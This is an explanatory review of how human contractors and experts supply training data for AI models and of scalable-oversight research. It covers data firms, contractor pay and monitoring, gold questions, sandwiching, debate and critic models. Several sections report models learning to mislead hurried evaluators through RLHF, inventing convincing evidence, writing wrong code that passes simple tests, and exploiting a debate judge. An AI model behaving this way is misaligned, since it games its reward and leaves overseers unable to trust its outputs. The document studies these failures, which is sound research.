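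He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, needed far fewer recordings. Two people made 312 in a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reconstructed the thoughts behind each action and proposed other reasonable actions at each step, which expanded the recordings into 27,000 training examples. The trained model succeeded 2.4 times as often as the model they started from and 10% more often, in relative terms, than Claude. Training on ten of Claude's attempts at each task worked less well, so the human recordings added something Claude did not supply alone. The reconstructed thoughts are still guesses. Claude could probably guess why someone opened a menu, but it might be wrong about why a neurologist distrusts a trial.

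Imitation can also teach a model to make confident claims about things it hasn't learned. A specialist who knows which migraine doses regulators have approved will state them confidently. A model that hasn't learned those doses can still pick up the confident tone, and may then state a wrong dose just as firmly. WebGPT's results are consistent with this. On a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3 with one prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions, while WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources, and in one case affirmed that thinking about a wish can make it come true. Nakano and colleagues didn't test whether the demonstrations caused WebGPT to attempt more answers.

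Nakano and colleagues' main safeguard in WebGPT was to have both people and models base answers on quoted sources, so that demonstrations taught the model to use information in front of it. WebGPT's answers were true more often than GPT-3's overall, which suggests this helped. But the contractors judged only whether the sources supported an answer, and Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewards a model for picking sources that merely look convincing. Developers can also add demonstrations of declining to answer. They need to test the model to choose the questions, because an expert's knowledge gaps are rarely the same as the model's.

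OpenCUA's developers let contractors leave errors in their recordings to teach the model to recover from mistakes, which flawless demonstrations never show. Claude compared the screens before and after each action and explained any error it found. The developers excluded the wrong actions from training but kept the later steps, whose reasoning could refer back to the mistakes. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a more artificial method, in which GPT-4o inserted a few faulty steps into good examples and added a restart after them.

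Both methods show a model how to recover from mistakes that a person made or another model invented. A model can practise recovering from its own mistakes only by making its own attempts, as it does in reinforcement learning.

### How much imitation is enough

Several recent experiments suggest that demonstrations mainly help get reinforcement learning started. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports that a search agent reached about the same final accuracy with or without demonstrations, but that without them training occasionally collapsed and the model produced garbled commands. In *ImagineAgent* (2026), a model trained without demonstrations used its image tools less and less as reinforcement learning went on.

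*ASTER* (2026) compared sets of demonstrations for models that solve problems with tools. When the demonstrations contained only a few short tool calls, the models learned to make shallow checks, and after reinforcement learning they did no better than a model that had seen no demonstrations.

Qu and colleagues found even more harm when they fine-tuned their model on full solutions to the hard mathematics problems. Its success rate on those problems was 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gave almost no advantage over reinforcement learning alone. Qu and colleagues think the written solutions differ so much from the model's own way of reasoning that copying them disrupts it.

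The same solutions were useful as hints. Qu and colleagues showed the model the shortest opening part of a solution that let it succeed at least once, then rewarded it for finishing correctly. They never trained it to reproduce the hint. Half of the training prompts had no hint, and the model gradually got better at those too, reaching 15.5% without hints. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 16 tries rose from 32.9% to 42.5%.

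To see why the skill carried over, they told the model not to repeat or rework anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. Going back over the given steps had apparently helped the model learn to reach similar points on its own.

Beliaev adjusted the length of the hints during training to keep the success rate near 50%, then withdrew them over roughly the last fifth. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this gave 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with the same training computation. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), varied suggestions about strategy worked better than partial solutions, with average scores of 43.8% and 41.5% on two mathematics competitions. The suggestions didn't have to contain correct reasoning, which could make them much cheaper for an expert to write.

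*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a second model, which is given the expert's solution. The learning model chooses each token only from those that both models rate as likely. This keeps the text close to what the learning model would write on its own, while the second model steers it towards the answer. When every ordinary attempt had failed, the method produced a correct one up to 80% of the time.

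These experiments don't establish a minimum number of demonstrations that applies to every task. Qu and colleagues used 256 hard problems, and *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also found that with a relatively small set of correct solutions, a model could learn from problems it had almost never solved. But these results come mostly from small models and from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. A developer could give a model the first half of a migraine review as a hint, but would still need someone to judge the second half.

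### When models write the demonstrations

For many tasks, people no longer write the starting demonstrations. *WebExplorer* (2025) trains a model to search and browse the web, as WebGPT did, but a commercial model produces the example sessions and the developers keep only those with correct answers. The developers of Tongyi DeepResearch, a research agent, filtered sessions from strong open models (*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2025). In *CRMWeaver* (2025), GPT-4.1 attempts business tasks, and the developers discard attempts whose results don't match the gold answer. They also discard attempts with very few steps, because the correct answer to some tasks is "None", which is easy to guess.

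Filtering works only if the model writing the demonstrations sometimes succeeds and the developer can recognise its successes. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts for each usable demonstration. Without a reliable gold answer, the developer can't tell which attempt to keep. So it matters that a person writes the demonstrations for tasks no available model can do. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their jobs for submitting AI output as their own work. If a contractor does this on a task models can't do, the developer will probably train on a failed attempt, believing an expert wrote it.

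## How contractor workforces are recruited, instructed and checked

A developer usually can't see how a contractor produced a demonstration or preference label, so it has to rely on how the contractor was chosen and instructed and how the result was checked. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its own researchers did most of the selection, instruction and checking for a team of about 40 contractors. Developers now also buy data from specialised firms, which may put thousands of contractors on one project.

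### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI screened contractors it found through Scale AI, a data firm, and the freelance site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and wrote replies to prompts that needed tact. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

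The test didn't measure specialist knowledge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 37% had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. That level of education was probably enough for most of the work, since OpenAI's customers asked for things like stories, summaries and book suggestions.

For each prompt, a contractor scored four to nine outputs from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about each, and then ranked them. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 preference labels and nine give 36. Labels from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the labels into one dataset, so they kept each prompt's labels together in training.

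The InstructGPT researchers revised the written instructions as they found confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. For the training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, especially on high-stakes subjects such as medicine. A migraine review with a wrong dose should therefore rank below a duller one without errors under the evaluation instructions, but it might have ranked higher under the training instructions.

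OpenAI's contractors had to guess what each user wanted, because they hadn't written most of the prompts. OpenAI stopped asking them whether an output was "potentially harmful", since the answer depended too much on how someone would use it.

The screened contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same sources without the screening test, agreed on about 77%. These figures don't suggest that screening made people more consistent, though one group may have judged harder comparisons than the other. Preferences learned from some of the screened contractors applied fairly well to the rest. Reward models trained on four-fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on.

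### From crowds to hired experts

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, reports that OpenAI gave no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 and later work. Much of the public information about newer workforces comes from data firms, which want to advertise their experts, and from journalists who interview workers.

The firms' early work needed little expertise. Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the data firm Invisible Technologies, calls it "commodity labeling", such as marking photographs as cat or dog. He told Fast Company Middle East (*How human expertise is quietly powering AI*) that projects now use many more people with master's degrees and doctorates. Josh Dzieza explains the change in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. Training on people's grades had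 produced chatbots that sounded smart but were unreliable. Models improved faster at programming, where software could check the results, so developers began paying professionals to write explicit criteria for other kinds of work.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It moved into training data when AI developers kept asking for professionals. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, also added an AI-training business. The Information reports that demand for human contractors to train AI sharply increased revenue at both companies (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*).

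| Firm | Reported figures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | More than 30,000 experts, with average pay above $85 an hour | Late 2025 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in annual revenue; up to $500 an hour for some experts | Late 2025 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Micro1 | Average pay of around $100 an hour | Late 2025 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Scale AI | More than 700,000 people with degrees | March 2026 | Dzieza |
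| Handshake | AI-training revenue of nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January | 2026 | The Information |

Mercor also said that it paid its experts more than $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that pays for about 17,600 hours of work a day, or roughly 35 minutes for each of 30,000 people, so most of them must work for Mercor part-time or intermittently.

Advertised pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, the median rate across 49 platforms was $50 an hour, according to the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Its *AI Training Rate Card* puts the median for medicine and nursing at $180 an hour on Handshake and $37 on Invisible. The platforms may be hiring in different countries or at different levels of seniority, and people do not always receive the advertised rate. Still, a developer that orders "medical experts" could get very different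 people depending on the vendor.

### One item from request to delivery

Suppose a developer finds that its model assesses migraine trials badly and orders 500 expert assessments from a data firm. The firm estimates how long each assessment will take, quotes a price and starts looking for neurologists. The deadline may be very short. Fitzpatrick says clients often expect Invisible to find 50 experts in a field such as computational biology overnight and to deliver usable data within a week.

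Some firms use AI interviewers to recruit at this speed. Contrary Research describes Mercor's as a structured 20-minute video assessment. One worker Dzieza interviewed, a marketing writer he calls Katya, talked on camera to an AI named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she would sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software.

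Each extra AI interview costs a firm almost nothing, so firms can interview far more people than they need. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. For the migraine project, a short interview might confirm that a candidate knows neurology but would reveal much less about whether they can explain in writing why they distrust a trial.

Onboarding can be hurried too. Mercor sent Katya her second offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening and scheduled the onboarding call for 45 minutes later. New contractors join a chat channel, where they receive instructions and wait for tasks.

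Each task on Katya's first project took several hours. She wrote a request someone might make to a chatbot, then the ideal response, then a detailed rubric for judging such responses. On the migraine project, a neurologist might supply a trial report, an ideal assessment of it, and a list of the weaknesses a good assessment must mention.

Sometimes the developer wants only "stumpers", requests that its model fails. These get harder to write as models improve. In late 2025, a linguist who had been submitting three or four a week could manage only one. Time pressure makes it tempting to accept any apparent failure, but, as with Humanity's Last Exam, the model may appear to fail because the contractor's own answer is wrong.

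Another contractor reviews the neurologist's finished item. If the rubric omits the number of patients who left the trial, the reviewer can add that point, return the item or reject it. Once the firm has enough accepted items, it delivers a batch to the developer, which studies how the data affects its model.

The firm usually pauses the project while it waits. The developer might then ask for longer assessments, accept only headache specialists, or move to another firm. Fitzpatrick says AI companies often order data from several firms and compare the results. If new instructions make each item take longer than the firm estimated, its quote will be too low, and it may cut pay or push contractors to work faster.

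### Gold questions, duplicates and reviewers

Most ways of checking contractors work best on short tasks with clear answers. One is to measure how often a contractor agrees with experts, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists as a standard screening criterion. A firm can keep measuring this during a project by hiding gold-standard questions among the tasks.

When there are few gold questions, chance has a large effect on who passes. A firm that drops anyone who gets fewer than 15 out of 20 right will wrongly drop about 20% of the contractors whose true accuracy is 80%, and keep about 25% of those whose true accuracy is only 65%. With 100 gold questions and the same 75% cutoff, these figures fall to about 9% and 2%. Answering 100 questions takes about 17 hours at ten minutes per comparison, but 100 migraine items at four hours each would take 400 hours.

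Another check is to give the same item to several contractors and use the majority answer. In OpenAI's work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three contractors matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single contractor. If each contractor were right 72% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 81% of the time:

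0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

The contractors may have shared some errors, and the researchers' own choices were sometimes doubtful. Either way, tripling the labelling cost gained only 5 percentage points. Excluding the contractors who agreed least with the others didn't help.

Review by a second person is cheaper than duplicate work because the reviewer doesn't start from nothing, but it is also less independent. A reviewer who has read a persuasive assessment may no longer notice what they would have written themselves. Discussion can also make judgments less independent. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they corrected each other's mistakes or one person persuaded the rest.

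Firms also monitor how contractors spend their time. According to Dzieza, Mercor uses a program called Insightful to record activity on contractors' computers. If a contractor stops typing for a few minutes, the program displays a prompt asking whether they have been working, and Mercor may not pay for time that the program classes as unproductive. This could catch somebody who bills for hours they didn't work, but it could also penalise a neurologist who spends ten minutes thinking about whether to trust a trial.

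### Estimating each contractor's reliability

A developer can also estimate contractors' reliability from the labels themselves, without gold questions or duplicates. One method adds a number for each contractor to the Bradley-Terry formula. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, write it as:

P(contractor k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k × [r(A) − r(B)])

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, as before, and α_k is the trust value of contractor k. If A scores 2 points higher than B, a contractor with a trust value of 1 should choose A about 88% of the time. With a trust value of 0.25, that falls to 62%, and at 0 it falls to 50%, the same as choosing at random. A contractor with a trust value of −1 should choose A about 12% of the time, so the developer can still learn from their labels by reversing them.

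Training adjusts the reward model's scores and each contractor's trust value together. When a contractor keeps choosing the response that the model scores higher, their trust value rises, and their later labels affect the scores more. Labels unrelated to the scores push the trust value towards zero, and labels that consistently contradict the scores push it below zero.

If every score and every trust value in the formula changes sign, the two minus signs cancel and the predictions stay the same. The labels alone therefore can't show whether the majority or the minority is right. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable contractors outnumber those who are consistently wrong. In simulations where this was true, their method chose the correct signs about 99% of the time. It also outperformed the other methods they tried on four simulated control tasks, but they didn't test it on paid workers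 judging text.

On a task that few people understand, the assumption may be false. Suppose nine generalists and one neurologist compare migraine reviews, and only the neurologist notices when a review gives an unapproved dose. The generalists prefer the more fluent reviews, so the reward model gives those higher scores. If the neurologist keeps choosing the other reviews, the neurologist's trust value will become negative, and each of those choices will then push the bad reviews' scores higher. To prevent this, the developer needs some comparisons whose answers it trusts regardless of what most contractors chose, and it probably has to get those from experts.

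### How pressure affects the data

Mercor pays by the hour but sets a target time for each task, which can work much like pay per task. A retail expert who wrote stumpers told Dzieza that her target fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. If her rate had been $50 an hour and a task still took her eight hours, she would have received $175, or about $22 for each hour she worked. Another contractor, a television producer, turned off the tracking software while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he exceeded the target. He had seen colleagues admit to exceeding theirs and disappear from the project the next day.

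Unpaid work also distorts the firm's records. If contractors log three and a half hours for work that takes them eight, the firm will think its target is reasonable. It may then quote the shorter time to the next client and dismiss contractors who report their hours honestly.

The retail expert eventually asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the result looked machine-written and, if so, make it sound more human. Data firms forbid this, and their employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen out AI-written work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. No comparable estimate exists for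 today's hired experts, so it is unclear whether higher pay and closer monitoring have reduced the share.

A contractor's credentials may also have little to do with the task. One graphic designer in her fifties tagged the contents of Instagram videos, and a chemist found work demonstrating poker and singing. They may have done this work well, but the number of degrees in a firm's workforce is a poor guide to who worked on a particular dataset. Managers may know less about the subject than the contractors do. Professionals in several fields told Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. When the television producer asked for guidance, he received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use his judgment.

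Contractors struggle to exercise good judgment when they don't know what their work is for. Firms call the customer "the client", give projects codenames, and use contracts that forbid workers to identify the customer, even to colleagues. One contractor spent his days marking the exact millisecond at which people in recordings started and stopped speaking. He guessed he was helping a chatbot converse more naturally, but nobody had told him. Ought, by contrast, required every task description to name the intended user and their goal. A neurologist who doesn't know whether a migraine assessment is for doctors or patients has to guess how much to explain.

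Secrecy protects the developer's plans but also prevents contractors from proving their experience to their next employer. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this helps AI developers keep pay down.

### Cancelled projects, replies and lawsuits

Two days after Katya joined her first project, Mercor paused it, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. In November 2025, Mercor ended a much larger project for Meta. More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, according to Briefly's summary of a Business Insider report, *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor then invited them to a new project. A contractor who accepted told Dzieza that it was the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21, without the earlier project's help channels or team leads.

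These interruptions happen partly because developers often don't know what data they need until they have trained on the first batch. But after a cancellation, workers who have learned the instructions may move on, and their replacements may repeat mistakes that the firm had already corrected. OpenAI's 40 contractors could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and nearly 90% of those who answered its survey thought the pay was fair.

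Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project-based contract work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She attributed many complaints to workers expecting something like a full-time job. The firms say they need tracking software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. Scale AI and others have said they took steps to address earlier complaints, or have emphasised their commitment to fair pay.

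Some contractors do well. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works for Mercor, told Fast Company Middle East that she tests models on questions that puzzled her in her practice, and hopes AI will relieve doctors of paperwork. Neither article is based on a representative sample, so they can't show how common these experiences are.

The main legal dispute is whether these workers are independent contractors, who generally have no right to overtime pay or paid breaks. California's ABC test requires a company to show that its contractors are free from its control, do work outside its usual business, and have their own independent businesses. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco over this, alleging that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce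 their pay (New England Biz Law Update, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025).

Scale disputed the workers' claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them. The law firm King & Siegel (*Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*) reports that the court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Workers have also sued Surge AI, and by March 2026 they had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, alleging that it exerted "extraordinary control" over people it classed as independent. Data firms may get better data by training contractors closely and monitoring their hours, but doing so also makes the contractors look more like employees.

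Glenn Danas, whose law firm is suing Mercor and several other platforms, points out that data firms can recruit elsewhere if workers in one place win better terms. The $16 rate on Mercor's new project was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states for the project, but that people already on it could continue at that rate.

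## What supervisors miss when they know too little

Even careful, honest contractors may approve a migraine review that recommends an unapproved dose, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to approve it too. Training an AI model with that reward model can then teach it to give confident wrong answers, even when it could have given correct but more cautious ones.

### How a wrong answer can outscore a correct one

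Suppose a user asks which dose of a drug prevents migraine, and the trials disagree. The model can confidently name one dose, or name the most likely dose and explain the disagreement. Raters give a confident answer 10 points if they notice no error and 0 if they notice one. They give a correct but hedged answer 4 points, because it is less convenient to use.

If the raters catch only half the errors, the average score of a confident wrong answer is:

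0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points

That is one point more than the hedged correct answer gets. If the raters caught 70% of errors, the wrong answer would average 3 points and the hedged correct answer would score higher.

If a share q of the model's confident answers are correct, those answers average 10q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 5q, which is always more than the 4 it gets for hedging. The model then has no incentive to hedge, however often it is wrong. A neurologist who caught every error would bring the average down to 10q, and confident answers would score higher than hedging only if more than 40% of them were right.

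Training can also reduce the share of errors that raters catch. Suppose half of the model's errors are arithmetic mistakes, which the raters always notice, and half are wrong doses, which they never notice. Training makes the arithmetic mistakes rare but not the wrong doses. The raters then approve nearly everything, and a developer who looks only at approval rates will think the model has almost stopped making mistakes.

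### Experts and non-experts on the same questions

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, shows how large the gap between experts and other skilled people can be. Specialists wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer choices. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

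Random guessing would score 25%, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. GPQA tested people on answering questions. Checking a model's answers may be easier, because the model's explanation suggests things to look up. But someone who can't find the answer in half an hour will often be unable to confirm it either.

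Models have since overtaken the experts. Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts mostly answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. LabIndex, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, reports that experts scored 81.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. The results for people still stand, but when a non-expert and a leading model give different answers to one of these questions, the non-expert is now far more likely to be wrong.

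### Training on hurried judgments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. The researchers had a reliable way to check both. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

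For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar answers, and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site whose visitors compare the outputs of two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people evaluate programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and the researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests.

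They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgments earned more money. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved many more of the wrong outputs afterwards:

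| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58%, and its mistake was much easier to find. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

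When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model's answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. However, the evaluators mostly lacked time rather than knowledge. Another half hour would have let anyone check the reading answers, but it would not be enough for a generalist to check a migraine review.

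The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. Later experiments have trained models through debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. One team found that debate judged by a weaker model improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another found that debate training led to less gaming of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did.

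### Sandwiching

Wen and colleagues could recognise misleading answers because they had better judgments to compare them with. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed a type of experiment that builds in this comparison. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group checks the result. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

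Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical writing than any doctor could read, along with a lot of bad advice, and by default it tended to answer like a random internet user. The challenge was to get the model's best advice without asking a doctor. Cotra wanted tasks with no simple automatic score, which ruled out games such as Go, where a program can learn from wins and losses. Cotra thought that if the same methods helped several groups with different levels of skill, they might keep working once models surpassed every expert.

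A later proposal set out four criteria for a good sandwiching project:

- Researchers need a reliable way to score the result, such as experts' answers.
- The model must be capable of doing better than the people who supervise it.
- Ordinary training on those people's feedback must fall short, mainly because it rewards the wrong thing and not because the model lacks ability.
- The researchers need a method they expect to work, preferably a simple one.

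One candidate project was to train a model to answer questions about a long document, using supervisors who could each see only short snippets of it. Scoring would be easy, since someone else could read the whole document. But a model trained on short documents might already do nearly as well, leaving little for a new method to improve. GPQA Diamond would be unsuitable for this kind of project today, because the best models outscore the experts who would have to check them.

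One objection was that such projects might reward the wrong kind of success, because when human feedback decides whether a project worked, the easiest way to succeed is to produce work that looks good to people. A critic compared the supervisors to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract. People have faced this problem for centuries and still have no good general solution.

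Cotra agreed that work could look good without being good, and replied that the experts should have no part in training, so that neither the model nor its supervisors see any of the experts' answers or ratings. The experts will then catch any answer that fools only the non-experts.

This answers the objection for errors that experts can recognise, but not for errors they share with non-experts or for tasks that no expert can judge. Researchers can also let expert knowledge into the experiment by accident. If they try twenty methods and keep the one whose results the experts liked best, the experts have helped to choose the method. In a stricter test, researchers would fix the method in advance and try it on a new task.

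### The experiment by Bowman and colleagues

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment at Anthropic. They recruited ten people through the data firm Surge AI. Five answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other five answered 100 questions about short stories, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. They could chat with an AI assistant but couldn't use the web.

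The experiment differed from Cotra's design in several ways. Participants talked to a model that had already been trained, and nobody trained it further. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real supervisors of a task that models can't yet do would not be shown the correct answers.

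| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results leave out one participant from each task, who did so well alone that the model had little to offer them.

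A common way to summarise such results is the performance gap recovered, the share of the improvement available from full expert supervision that a cheaper method achieves:

gap recovered = (assisted score − baseline score) / (expert score − baseline score)

One person working with the model closed about 40% of the gap between the model's best score and the expert score on exam questions (9.8 of 24.4 points), and 37% of the gap on reading. These figures are rough because the expert scores come from other work and nobody measured how well a model would do under expert supervision.

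Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to test each option in a fresh conversation. Some asked for quotations they could look up in the story. Even so, the model made them overconfident. When the group's combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the gains: participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This evidence is only suggestive, since people probably exchange more messages about harder questions.

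A rough calculation supports the explanation. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions, and guesses when unsure, knows about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, they will score:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

The participants scored 75.4%, so they may not have needed any skill at judging the model's answers. The same calculation predicts about 72% for timed reading, but they scored 76.8%, so checking the answers against the story probably helped. Deferring works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

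Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) later used sandwiching for more open-ended work in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They tested whether non-experts could specify a professional website by answering small questions, though most of their users were simulated.

### Models that point out errors

A developer can also give a non-expert a second model that looks for mistakes in the first model's work. OpenAI trained such a critic, CriticGPT, to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of each program, and OpenAI trained the critic on those ratings.

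The inserted bugs made the critiques much easier to judge, because a contractor who knows where the bug is can see whether a critique mentions it, even if they wouldn't have noticed the bug themselves. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the contractors agreed less often about the critiques and the critics did much worse. The same method could work for migraine reviews. A neurologist could change one dose or delete one trial, and a generalist could check whether a critique mentioned the change. But the mistakes people insert may differ from the ones models make.

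CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors did when they reviewed the same code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they tended to write short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to people's 63% of the time.

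The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but added more false alarms and trivial complaints. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 8 of those 10 and also 18 of the 90 sound programs. A contractor who believes all 26 warnings will reject 18 sound programs along with the 8 bad ones. A programmer can often test a warning by running the code, but a generalist has no equally quick way to test a claim that a migraine trial was biased.

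Contractors who edited the critic's review caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false alarms. Their main contribution was removing bad criticisms.

McAleese and colleagues also applied the critic to ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from contractors believing a persuasive critique, but the critic probably did find many real errors. The researchers did not test whether labels made with the critic's help produce a better model, because that would have meant repeating the whole training process.

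### When help makes people too trusting

Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to answer questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and GPT-4 suggested the correct one 75% of the time. Participants saw its answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

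The list didn't help. Participants who received it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead research in a useful direction. Ten people who worked without any AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 assisted participants, although ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

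After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have looked for support for the answer they had already seen, and a wrong answer usually contains some true statements that people can confirm by searching. In the second part of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

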